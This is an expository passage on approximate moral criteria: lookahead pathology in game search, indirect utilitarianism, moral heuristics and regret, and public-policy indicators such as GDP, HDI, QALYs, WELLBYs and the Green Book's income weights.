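Someone who has thought this hard about whether to vote may be an unusually good judge, and so should vote. But that person's time is worth more elsewhere. Friends may see staying at home as disloyal, which would reduce the person's influence for good, though standing up for one's convictions stimulates useful discussion. These later considerations involve effects that the formula leaves out.

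Some of the reversals come from treating each new consideration as decisive. A voter who thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.51 or 0.8 can average the two results. The expected benefit is then 3.1 hours, which is enough to justify the trip, and hearing either argument again does not change this result. But averaging cannot account for considerations that nobody has thought of yet, which are the worrying ones.

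Bostrom thought that people meet such ladders more often when they try to be thorough utilitarians than when they pursue ordinary aims, such as a healthy family and a successful career. He offered four possible explanations:

- Billions of people have pursued ordinary aims and learned from the results, and evolution may have given people preferences that they are able to satisfy. Utilitarianism also counts events billions of years away, about which nobody has any experience.
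- The utilitarian goal is itself hard to understand. If the universe is infinite, for example, it may already contain infinite welfare, and it is unclear how anyone could increase the total.
- Humanity may be near a turning point in history, close enough to affect it but too far away to see clearly how. This matters more to a utilitarian, because few people value a billion years of life a million times as much as a thousand.
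- People may have discovered powerful new ways of thinking about these questions only recently, and may still be finding the first important results.

How long the reversals will continue depends on which explanation is right. If recent discoveries are the cause, surprises should become rarer as researchers work through them. If the cause is a lack of experience, the surprises may never stop, since nobody can observe the distant future and report back. Bostrom suggested avoiding irrevocable actions and investing in further analysis. He also suggested giving more weight to near-term aims while one's view of the distant future remains unstable. This resembles the later proposal to set aside effects about which one is clueless.

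### When looking further ahead makes choices worse

Samuel's method of correcting weights relied on deeper search giving more reliable scores, as it generally does in chess and checkers. But Nau (1980) showed in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in infinitely many possible games, searching deeper makes a program's decisions "more and more random". Judea Pearl and others studied other artificial games with this property.

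The reason is that minimax can amplify errors in the scores. In one example game, each player always has two moves, every final position is randomly a win or a loss, and the player to move has a won position 62 per cent of the time. The program's score is wrong for one position in ten, at every depth. A position is lost for the player to move only if both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. To recognise a lost position by looking one half-move ahead, the program has to judge both resulting positions correctly, and the chance of that is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Looking ahead makes won positions easier to recognise, but not by enough to compensate.

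| Half-moves searched | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the program misjudges a position | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 19% |

Chess and other real games differ from this one in at least two ways. First, positions a move apart tend to have similar values in chess, and *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes this dependence as the most common explanation of why real games avoid the problem. Second, chess games can end early. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran the same program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search led to worse decisions when the function recognised wins only at the very end of the game, but not when it recognised wins at various stages.

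In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these explanations together. According to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found that deeper search does most harm when there are many moves to choose from, nearby positions differ greatly in value, and the score can take only a few values. They found the problem was not widespread in real games, although it occurred in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah.

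Moral choices seem to meet several of these conditions. People have many options, and a delay of a few seconds can change who is born. If Dennett is right that life has no equivalent of checkmate, moral choices also lack the definite results along the way that removed the problem in Abramson's experiment. But the comparison is loose, because minimax assumes an opponent who always picks the worst outcome for the player, and the future is not such an opponent. Researchers have found the same effect in problems with a single agent, so it doesn't require an opponent, but nobody has measured it in moral reasoning.

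Looking further ahead is more likely to help when definite results arrive along the way. A hospital that compares two treatments by survival after five years instead of five weeks will usually make a better choice, because it can count the patients who are still alive. It has no comparable results to count when judging how each treatment will affect the twenty-fifth century.

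## What makes an approximate criterion a good one

A hospital that compares treatments by five-year survival is using a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the true value of a choice because it is easier to assess. Many moral philosophers think people should also use proxies for most decisions, even if only the total consequences of an act make it right or wrong. They have to explain how a theory can be correct when its supporters use a different criterion to make decisions, and how to tell a good proxy from a bad one.

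### Correct standards that people do not use

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's welfare. Critics often point to difficulties and paradoxes in applying it. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these arguments fail because the critics do not clearly separate an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. No chess player can compute Shannon's exact function f(P), but a move that turns a won position into a lost one is still a mistake. Similarly, an act can be wrong because of consequences nobody could have worked out.

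A standard can even give someone a reason to stop thinking about it, if they would meet it better that way. *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. When he does, he plays better and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He still wants to win, and he would have given up the new approach if his results had got worse.

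Railton's "sophisticated hedonist" treats happiness as the player treats winning. He wants the happiest life available to him, so he studies the happiest people who resemble him. He finds that few of them think about their own happiness when they act, and that many have strong loyalties to their friends, so he tries to become a loyal friend. He need not act for the sake of happiness, but he would live differently if his way of life were incompatible with the happiest life he could lead. Railton adds that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly give up some happiness for other values. If so, a hedonist would have a reason to stop believing in hedonism, because his life would then better meet the hedonist standard.

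Railton applies the same reasoning to morality. His suggested criterion of rightness is a weighted sum, much like the formula Bostrom left blank. The right act is the one that contributes most, in the long run, to happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. Railton assigned no weights and considered any such list tentative. *The Alienation Objection* describes a sophisticated consequentialist as someone committed to a life that meets the consequentialist standard but not especially concerned with thinking like a consequentialist. Railton's example is Juan, who does things for his wife because he loves her, not because he has calculated that a good marriage adds to the sum.

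Cocking and Oakley (1995) object that this does not solve the problem. Even if Juan never thinks about the sum, he is disposed to leave any relationship that stops contributing to it, and someone with that disposition may seem a poor friend whatever his present motives. A consequentialist could answer, as Railton's hedonist would, that if the disposition spoils friendships, and friendships matter enough, people should try to lose it. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against living by a consequentialist standard than against the truth of that standard.

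In 1981, the philosopher R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, people select moral principles by working out what would do most good, and at the intuitive level they apply those principles without working it out again. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited powers of thought, who would need only the critical level, and a "prole" incapable of critical thought, who would need only the intuitive one. People fall between these extremes and need both, and Hare considered the exact mixture a question for psychology. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) calls views like Hare's and Railton's "indirect utilitarianism". The idea of living by rules chosen for their results is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* quotes George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that moral rules serve the good of mankind but that "our practice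 must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

### The demand for guidance

Telling someone to do "whatever is best" doesn't help them decide what to do. The philosopher Holly Smith distinguishes several responses to the demand that a moral theory be usable. One is to deny that being hard to use counts against a theory's truth. Another is to adopt a simpler theory that people can use. Smith prefers to keep the original theory as the account of what makes actions right and to add decision guides for people who cannot apply it directly.

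Usability alone is easy to achieve. Anyone can follow the rule "always choose the first option mentioned", but that doesn't make it a better account of morality. A theory that nobody can apply is still useful because it sets the aim that decision guides should serve. Choosing the guides is the harder problem for Smith's approach. It seems that people could learn which guide leads to the best results only by doing the calculation that the guide was supposed to save them.

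A guide also needs conditions for when to set it aside. W. D. Ross imagined a case in which keeping a promise produces 1,000 units of good and breaking it produces 1,001. Keeping the promise loses only one unit, but someone who never breaks a promise will also keep one at the cost of a life. Critics call this "rule worship". Adding exceptions to avoid it may make the rule require the same acts as act utilitarianism and be just as hard to apply, a problem known as "collapse". Even with only one exception, limited by one condition, a principle Hare wrote out took 43 words.

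Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, propose treating moral rules as chess players treat maxims. A player tries to control the centre of the board, but gives up the centre if she sees how to force checkmate in three moves. Whether someone should consider an exception depends on whether the expected benefit of thinking about it outweighs the effort. Suppose that following a maxim is worth 0, that breaking it is equally likely to gain or lose 2*x*, and that some thought would reveal which. A person who thinks first will break the maxim in the half of cases where that gains 2*x* and follow it otherwise, so thinking is worth *x* on average. If the effort of thinking is equivalent to a loss of 5, she should think when *x* is 100 and simply follow the maxim when *x* is 1.

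One of their examples is a friend who asks where his weapon is. Whether to consider lying is ordinarily a close call. But if the friend has become ill and seems likely to hurt someone, the stakes are high enough that one should consider lying, and then lie if that would prevent the harm.

This explains how a rule can be firm in everyday life and still give way in an emergency. It does not completely solve the problem of guidance, because a person has to estimate *x* before knowing what further thought would reveal. Agrawal and Danks reply that people only approximate this calculation, and cite evidence that people adjust how much they deliberate to the stakes. They don't explain how people make the estimate. People may also never find out which promises they should have broken, whereas chess players learn from lost games when a maxim is unsafe.

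### Signposts

Bostrom suggested a test for signposts, his term for quantities that people might use as guides. A good signpost must be "visible from afar", meaning that people can tell whether a particular action would raise or lower it. They must also have strong reason to be sure whether more of it is better or worse.

He gave two examples of criteria that fail. "Maximise expected value" has a known sign, since more expected value is better by definition for anyone who accepts that goal, but it is not visible from afar. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to apply, because anyone can count the people and think of ways to attract more, but it is hard to say whether having more people there would be good.

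A rough calculation shows why a signpost needs both properties. Suppose a person judges whether an action would raise some quantity and whether more of that quantity is better, and her errors in the two judgements are independent. She will be right about whether the action is good if both judgements are right, or if both are wrong, since the errors then cancel. The percentages below are illustrative.

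| Signpost | Right about the action's effect on it | Right about its sign | Right about the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| People in this room | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A compromise | 90% | 90% | 82% |

Someone who knows either the effect or the sign perfectly, but has no idea about the other, does no better than tossing a coin. She does much better with a quantity for which she can judge both fairly reliably.

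Earlier evidence supports Bostrom's emphasis on signs. Dawes's random weights and Samuel's checkers program both worked only with the right signs. But some moral factors may have no fixed sign, as Moore's example of malicious pleasure suggests.

Bostrom also wrote that a general goal such as expected value holds whatever the facts are, while a more specific, practical goal is correct only if certain empirical assumptions are true. He recommended making a principle as usable as possible while keeping those assumptions as weak as possible. Knowing whether an effect is positive or negative is not enough for most choices, because an action can raise one good quantity and lower another. Bostrom set aside how much difference an action would make so that people could first work out which direction to go.

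### Measuring a proxy by its mistakes

A full evaluation function ranks all the available options, but someone who acts on an approximate one takes only the option it ranks highest. Errors further down the ranking may do no harm, so judging the approximation by how closely its ranking agrees with the true one can be very misleading. Regret, the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen, measures the harm directly.

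Suppose six actions have true values of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and −50. Proxy P ranks the −50 action first and the other five in the correct order. Proxy Q ranks the best action first and the other five in reverse order.

| Place in the ranking | True ranking | Proxy P | Proxy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | −50 | 10 |
| 2nd | 9 | 10 | −50 |
| 3rd | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 4th | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 5th | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6th | −50 | 6 | 9 |
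| Pairs in the right order | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Regret | 0 | 60 | 0 |

P gets twice as many comparisons right as Q, but anyone who follows P brings about the disaster. Anyone who follows Q does the best thing possible, even though Q is wrong about two thirds of the comparisons.

Q is unreliable, however, because it ranks the disaster second. If the best action is unavailable, someone who follows Q will choose the disaster, with a regret of 59. A fairer test averages regret over the sets of options a person might face.

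| Available actions | Average regret with P | Average regret with Q |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 60 | 0 |
| Five, with one missing at random | 49.8 | 9.8 |
| Two, picked at random | 19.3 | 16 |

Q misranks twice as many pairs as P, but has lower average regret even when people choose between only two actions. Many of Q's errors rank an action worth 7 above one worth 8, which adds very little regret, while all of P's errors rank the disaster above a better action. Avoiding the disaster and picking at random among the other actions is a far cruder rule, but it is safer than either P or Q. With all six actions available, its average regret is only 2.

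Most of the figures for moral formulas measure agreement, not regret. A formula that predicts 90 per cent of someone's choices about kidney patients could make small errors in the other 10 per cent, or terrible ones like the Moral Machine formula's mistake about humans and animals. The location of the large errors also matters, because an option that the formula greatly overrates is more likely to be ranked first.

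Agrawal and Danks use Russian roulette to show how badly ordinary deliberation can handle rare disasters. In their example, pulling the trigger brings a thrill worth 1 with a probability of 5/6 and death, worth minus a billion, with a probability of 1/6. A person who pictures possible results as often as they would occur, and refuses to play only if she pictures her death, still has a 16 per cent chance of playing after picturing ten results. She would need to picture 51 to reduce that chance to about one in ten thousand. Someone who always refuses to play does better without any deliberation. Agrawal and Danks conclude that it is rational for people to give extreme outcomes more attention than their probability would suggest, and for some moral rules to reflect this.

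### Checking without a record of true values

Calculating regret requires true values, and ethics has no record of them, so people have to use substitutes. Each substitute depends on its own moral assumptions.

The usual substitute is considered judgement, the verdicts people still accept after careful thought. According to Railton, the best-developed method is to imagine two lives or two worlds that differ in a single respect and ask whether rational, well-informed and experienced people would prefer one of them. He uses Nozick's "experience machine" this way to test the formula "maximise happiness". The machine would give its user any experiences she wanted, yet most people dislike the idea of spending their lives in it. Railton infers that people value more than their own states of mind.

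Nobody is perfectly rational or informed, however, so people have to give more weight to the judgements of those who come closest. Railton pointed out that they can only go by who they *think* comes closest. A hedonist might regard someone who refuses the experience machine as sentimental, and so discount the judgement that was supposed to test hedonism. Railton thought that studying other societies and periods could broaden the evidence, but people would still interpret it in light of their own values.

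Another check is whether different moral theories support the same proxy. If they do, people can use it without settling which theory is true. Bostrom described an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. He thought this procedure was unlikely to produce a completely crazy recommendation. One could also look for acts with low regret on every theory, where regret is how far an act falls short of the best one available. Suppose no available act is worth more than 10 on any theory. An act worth 8 on all of them has a regret of at most 2, whereas an act worth 10 on one theory and −50 on another could have a regret of 60.

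This comparison assumes that the theories share a scale, which is even harder to establish than a shared scale for two people's welfare. Someone also has to decide which theories get seats and how many each gets. Philosophers usually assess theories by how well they fit considered judgements, so agreement among theories may reflect the same judgements counted several times.

Checking a criterion against short-run results relies less on intuitions about cases. A health charity might choose projects by cost per treatment and find out three years later whether the projects that scored well had saved more lives. This could expose a bad proxy, much as Samuel's program corrected its weights by looking a few moves ahead. But the charity has assumed that saving lives is what counts. It has also assumed that results after three years are a good guide to total effects, which philosophers who worry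 about cluelessness deny.

A proxy that passes all these checks has more support than a proxy that passes only one, as long as the checks do not share the same errors. The checks are probably most reliable at detecting disasters that appear quickly and nearly every theory condemns. The example of the six actions suggests that detecting such disasters is very useful.

### Moral rules that misfire

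Everyday moral rules are proxies too. Psychologists call such shortcuts heuristics and have studied how they produce errors as well as quick answers. Agrawal and Danks mention Jonathan Baron, Cass Sunstein and Gerd Gigerenzer among the writers who have identified moral intuitions that resemble known biases in decision-making.

An experiment that Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003 shows how a sensible rule can lead to a bad choice. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2 per cent chance of dying from the crash. Drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance of dying from the crash and a further 0.01 per cent chance of being killed by the airbag. More than two thirds chose the first car, which was almost twice as dangerous. When other participants compared risks of 2 per cent and 1.01 per cent without any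 mention of airbags, they preferred the lower risk. A plausible explanation is that people have a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust, which works well for babysitters and security guards but makes no sense when applied to airbags.

That choice is a mistake by the participants' own standards, since they presumably wanted to survive. Many supposed misfires are more controversial. In a 1993 study by Baron and Ilana Ritov, participants set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed people. Most, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty whether it would lead the company to make a safer product or to stop production and leave only less safe products on sale. Someone who thinks the purpose of penalties is to prevent harm will call this an error, but a retributivist, who thinks penalties should match the seriousness of the wrong, may not.

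Each side can also make this accusation against the other. A utilitarian can say that the ban on killing innocent people is a heuristic for promoting welfare, and that it misfires when one death would save twenty lives. An opponent can say that promoting welfare is a heuristic for what morality requires, and that it misfires in the same case. Because they disagree about what a heuristic should approximate, the case cannot settle which of them is right.

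### When rules do better than calculation

Even someone whose only aim is good consequences may do better by following a rule that is sometimes wrong than by weighing costs and benefits. Will Bennis, Douglas Medin and Daniel Bartels argued in 2010 that researchers had been too quick to treat such weighing as the superior method. Experiments often specify the options and exactly what will follow from each, but people can clearly foresee the consequences in only a narrow range of cases. In other cases, it is uncertain whether calculation leads to the best outcomes, and following moral rules may sometimes lead to better ones.

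The six actions show how this can happen. Suppose a rule always selects the action worth 8. A person who calculates instead finds the action worth 10 in 19 cases out of 20, but in the other case she makes an error and causes the disaster. Her average result is (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 50) = 7, so the rule does better. Calculating is better only if she causes the disaster in fewer than one case in thirty. A method that has to estimate more can make more errors, which is a related reason why equal weights beat fitted weights in some of Dawes's comparisons.

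This argument depends on the size and frequency of the errors, so it does not favour rules in every case. A hospital with good data on two drugs should compare the numbers. A politician who thinks he has calculated that a lie to voters will do more good than harm has much less data, and a personal interest in the answer.

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen extend the case for heuristics to people who are clueless about the distant future. If only the total consequences matter, such people may be unable to decide, or may have to spend enormous effort investigating trivial choices. Thorstad and Mogensen respond by distinguishing a rational procedure from a choice with the best consequences. A person with limited time and information can be rational to use a heuristic that simplifies or ignores the long-term effects of her choice.

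This is a good reason not to investigate how every shopping trip will affect the distant future, since doing so would certainly take effort and we would be unlikely to learn anything. But it is a much weaker reason to believe that a heuristic tracks total value. A rule that ignores the long term may be the best procedure available to a clueless person and still have enormous regret that she has no way to detect.

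### Rules that approximate agreement

All these defences of rules assume that the target is the total good, but Agrawal and Danks note that a different criterion of rightness may lead to different maxims. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose such a criterion as part of a psychological theory. On their account, an ideal moral judgement is one that rational people would agree to if they bargained. They do not claim to explain all of moral thought.

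People rarely have time to negotiate everything, so they use two kinds of shortcut. They agree on reusable standards, as fishermen do when they set rules for a shared fishery instead of bargaining over each catch. They also imagine how a negotiation would go. Levine and colleagues argue that much of what psychologists call "utilitarian" thinking (weighing outcomes) and "deontological" thinking (following rules about which acts are allowed) consists of low-effort ways to approximate an agreement. Maximising welfare would then be one proxy for agreement rather than the goal itself.

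One of their examples shows the difference between the targets clearly. Two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. A standard prediction, the Nash bargaining solution, is that they will choose the division with the largest product of their gains. The last row of the table adds another division for comparison.

| Tokens for each | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Total | Product |
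|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | $5 | $10 | $15 | 50 |
| 7 and 3 | $7 | $6 | $13 | 42 |

Giving every token to the second person produces the largest total, but the first person has no reason to accept it. The theory predicts that they will agree on five tokens each. An equal-split rule therefore has a regret of $5 if the target is total benefit and none if the target is agreement. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people divided resources much as the theory predicts and considered the results fair.

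The Nash product in the earlier comparison of welfare rules multiplied people's levels of welfare. Here it multiplies what each person gains compared with having no agreement, so the result depends on bargaining power, and a person who needs the deal less gets more. Suppose the first person could walk away and receive $4 elsewhere. Five tokens would then gain her only $1, and the product would be 1 × 10 = 10. Seven tokens would gain her $3 and the second person $6, for the highest possible product, 3 × 6 = 18.

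Bargaining power may help explain which rules people adopt, but it is strange to include it in a measure of goodness. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that some people in society have little or no bargaining power, and that many others believe these people still have basic rights. A rule could exactly match the outcome of rational bargaining and still give people without power almost nothing.

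## Indicators used in public policy

Governments have used simple formulas for decades to compare countries, medicines and building projects. Officials rarely claim that these formulas define goodness, so the fair way to judge them is as proxies, by what they include, how they combine it and what they leave out.

### GDP and Wealth Plus

Gross domestic product, the first term in Bostrom's policy formula, is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up spending:

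GDP = household consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

GDP weights goods and services by their prices, so one £20,000 car counts as much as 10,000 loaves of bread at £2 each. It leaves out unpaid work. If two neighbours stop looking after their own children and each pays the other £20,000 a year for childcare, GDP rises by £40,000 a year, although the children get much the same care.

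Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from such estimates, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made similar complaints in a speech that the Daily Tribune published as *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026). Deforestation and overfishing add to GDP, and a pound of income counts the same whether it goes to a billionaire or a poor family.

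The economist Tyler Cowen accepts many of these complaints but still thinks growth should be the main goal of policy. In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, he proposes a broader total called Wealth Plus, which adds leisure, household production and the benefits of a good environment to what GDP counts. His rule is to maximise the sustainable growth of Wealth Plus, choosing only among options that respect basic human rights.

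Cowen's case rests largely on compound growth. An economy that grows by 1 per cent a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, and one that grows by 2 per cent is 7.2 times as large. Cowen calculates that if the US economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were. He gives future people's welfare the same weight as present people's, so he does not discount these later gains. He also thinks growth avoids two problems that affect other goals. Much richer societies tend to do better on health, education and opportunity together, so people who weight those goods differently can still agree on growth. And although nobody can foresee the remote effects of a small benefit, a very large benefit may outweigh that uncertainty.

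The compounding argument applies only to policies that raise the growth rate for a long time. A reform that adds one percentage point for five years leaves the economy about 5 per cent larger, which is welcome but much smaller than the difference between 2.7 and 7.2. Cowen's rule also limits redistribution to what helps sustainable growth, so a poor person today could go without help for the sake of much richer people a century later. A prioritarian would object to that even if total welfare rose.

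Much of the difficulty also lies in applying the terms "Sustainable" and "Plus." Applying "Sustainable" requires predicting whether today's growth will cause a collapse later. Applying "Plus" requires putting a price on an hour of leisure or a clean river, and Cowen supplies no such prices. GDP is easy to observe partly because it leaves these things out.

### The United Nations dashboard

In May 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an independent group, the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, to recommend a limited set of indicators that would complement GDP. The group published *Counting What Counts* (2026) the following May. The report's main proposal is a dashboard of 31 indicators covering peace, human rights and respect for the planet; current wellbeing; equity and inclusion; and sustainability and resilience (United Nations timeline, 2026). About half come from the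 Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015. Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31.

A dashboard has no formula for combining its indicators, so it is not yet an evaluation function. It can rank one country above another only if the first does at least as well on every indicator and better on some. If the indicators were independent coin tosses, one of two countries would do better on all 31 indicators about once in a billion comparisons. Real indicators tend to rise and fall together, which makes this result more likely, but many pairs of countries would remain unranked.

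Governments disagree about whether to go further. On 4 September 2026 they received a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions and set out elements of a possible framework. Some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. Talks led by Spain and Malaysia are due to resume on 10 November, with the aim of negotiating a General Assembly resolution.

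### The Human Development Index

The UN already publishes a composite index. Since 1990 its development programme has ranked countries by the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income. Each component normally runs from 0 to 1:

- Health = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ 65
- Education = the average of (adults' mean years of schooling ÷ 15) and (the years a child can expect ÷ 18)
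- Income = (ln *y* − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100), where *y* is national income per person in dollars, adjusted for local prices

The Human Development Index uses the logarithm of income per person, so an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of its three components, which measure health, education and income. It is now their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

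| Components | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The first two countries tie under the old method because the second country's high scores on two components fully make up for its low score on the third. The balanced country ranks higher under the new method. The last row shows the second country with its weakest component lowered by 0.1 and the other two raised to their maximum. These changes raise the arithmetic mean but lower the geometric mean.

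The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected that the new formula gives too little weight to length of life in poor countries. Suppose a country has a life expectancy of 55.75 years and an income per person of about $520, which give it a health component of 0.55 and an income component of 0.25. If income rises to about $620, the income component rises by a tenth to 0.275. The geometric mean then stays the same even if the health component falls to 0.5, a loss of 3.25 years of life expectancy. With the arithmetic mean, the same rise in income would offset a loss of only 1.6 years. The results differ because the geometric mean penalises imbalance, so it gives the most weight to gains in the lowest component, which in this country is income.

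The HDI also omits political freedom, the environment and inequality within a country. The development programme publishes a separate version that adjusts for inequality, so users have to decide which index to follow.

### Years of health and wellbeing

Health services need a measure that can compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies years of life by a weight for their quality. Full health has a weight of 1, death has a weight of 0, and states that people consider worse than death can have negative weights. Ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs. A treatment that raises the weight of those ten years to 0.9 adds 2 QALYs, the same as two extra years in full health.

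In Britain the weights come from a questionnaire about health and a formula that turns the answers into a single number. Researchers build the formula by asking members of the public which aspects of health matter most to them, as NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service in England, explains in its consultation on a new version. NICE then compares a treatment's extra cost with the QALYs it adds. If a drug costs £15,000 more than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY, it costs £30,000 per QALY.

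NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY when it appraises medicines, up from £20,000 to £30,000. It expects the change to let it approve three to five more medicines a year. NICE accepts higher prices for some severe diseases and those linked to health inequalities, and uses a range of £100,000 to £300,000 for treatments of ultra-rare diseases. The basic formula treats all QALYs alike, so NICE has had to add terms for other things people care about.

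The most serious objection is that QALYs discriminate against disabled people. Suppose a drug gives patients four more years of life. If they are otherwise healthy, it adds 4 QALYs, and at £30,000 per QALY the health service would pay up to £120,000. If they have a disability that the drug does not treat, and each year of their lives is therefore weighted at 0.5, it adds 2 QALYs and the limit falls to £60,000. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because people who already have a disability also have a weaker claim to life-saving treatment.

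Defenders reply that NICE compares treatments and does not choose between individual patients, so a disabled person can receive any drug it has approved for her condition. They add that the quality weights often help disabled people, because if every year of life counted equally, a treatment that relieved a disability without prolonging life would have no measured benefit. This is a good reason to keep measuring quality, but the problem remains for drugs that prolong life with a disabling condition. One remedy is to count added years equally for everyone and use quality weights only for improvements in health. Four added years in severe pain would then count the same as four in full health.

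The weights also depend on whose judgements are used. The public often imagines a disability to be worse than people who live with it report. Using disabled people's ratings would increase the measured value of prolonging their lives but reduce that of treating their disability.

The wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is based on people's ratings of their own lives. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, defines it as a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Officials estimate a policy's effect from statistical links between life satisfaction and other facts about people's lives, rather than by asking people how much the policy has helped them. Studies of these links find that unemployed people are less satisfied than people in work, even after allowing for their lower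 income, a harm that GDP does not measure.

The central value of a WELLBY is £13,000, according to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the official range as £10,000 to £16,000. The Treasury chose the lower figure to be consistent with the value it already placed on a QALY, and took the upper one from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. It published the guidance in 2021. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update it, and she made no commitment to do so (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

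Suppose a course for lonely pensioners costs £1.2 million and raises the life satisfaction of 200 people by half a point for a year. That is 100 WELLBYs, worth £1.3 million at the central value and £1 million at the lower one, so the benefit exceeds the cost only at the central value. The result is the same whether the pensioners move from 2 to 2.5 or from 8 to 8.5. The calculation also uses people's answers without adjustment, so someone who has come to expect very little may appear to need no help.

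### Weighting money by who receives it

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses from a project in money. An extra £1,000 usually does more for a poor household than for a rich one, so the Green Book lets officials multiply each group's gains by a welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)¹·³

Officials first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. The exponent of 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. It resembles the *g* in the prioritarian formula, but its purpose is to convert money into welfare. A utilitarian can then add up the welfare, while a prioritarian would give further priority to the worse off.

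Suppose a £6 million transport budget could pay for either a rail link to a suburb with a median income of £45,000 or better buses in a town with a median income of £20,000. The national median is £30,000, and taxpayers with about that income would pay for either option. The rail link would bring the suburb £12 million in benefits, and the buses would bring the town £8 million. With an exponent of 1.3, the suburb's weight is 0.59 and the town's is 1.69. The table shows the benefits before subtracting the cost.

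| Exponent | Rail link (£ million) | Buses (£ million) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 12.0 | 8.0 | Rail link |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | Buses |
| 1.3 | 7.1 | 13.6 | Buses |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 14.7 | Buses |

The weights reverse the ranking, as does any exponent above 0.5. The Treasury uses more than one figure for the exponent. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting assumes 1.0 when it compares benefits in different years, and cites studies that found 1.3 and 1.5. The buses rank higher under all of these figures, though by different margins.

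The same choice matters much more to Cowen's argument for growth. With an exponent of 1.3, a century of 1 per cent annual income growth gives a household on today's median income a welfare gain worth 0.86 times its current income, at today's value of a pound. Growth of 2 per cent gives a gain worth 1.49 times its current income. The faster growth makes the household 2.7 times as rich as the slower growth would, but the welfare gain is only 1.7 times as large, and no amount of further growth could raise the gain above 3.3 times current income. With an exponent of 1.0, the gain has no ceiling. Cowen could answer that growth also pays for discoveries, such as new vaccines, whose value a household's income does not measure.

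Weights make sense for gains in money, but applying them to benefits that already have the same value for everyone can also adjust for income twice. The Treasury, for example, uses one average value for preventing a death, whatever the income of the people at risk. If officials multiplied that value by the town's weight, preventing a death there would count for nearly three times as much as preventing one in the suburb.

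Officials who use weights must show the unweighted figures too, and the Green Book tells them not to choose by a single number. They must also consider risks, benefits they cannot express in money, and the effect on public finances. A project may therefore be worth doing even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs. The formula is only one part of the judgement about value for money. That judgement is limited in scope, because the Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom.

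The United States briefly adopted weights. In November 2023, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced the 2003 version of Circular A-4, its guidance to federal agencies on assessing regulations (OMB 2023). The revision gave agencies the option of using weights based on the declining value of extra income, according to *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), and it suggested an exponent of 1.4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and that OMB rescinded it in February 2025. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the withdrawal to January, when President Trump signed the executive order that required it. Under the 2003 version, which is in force again, agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses,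 but they have no formula for weighting the results.

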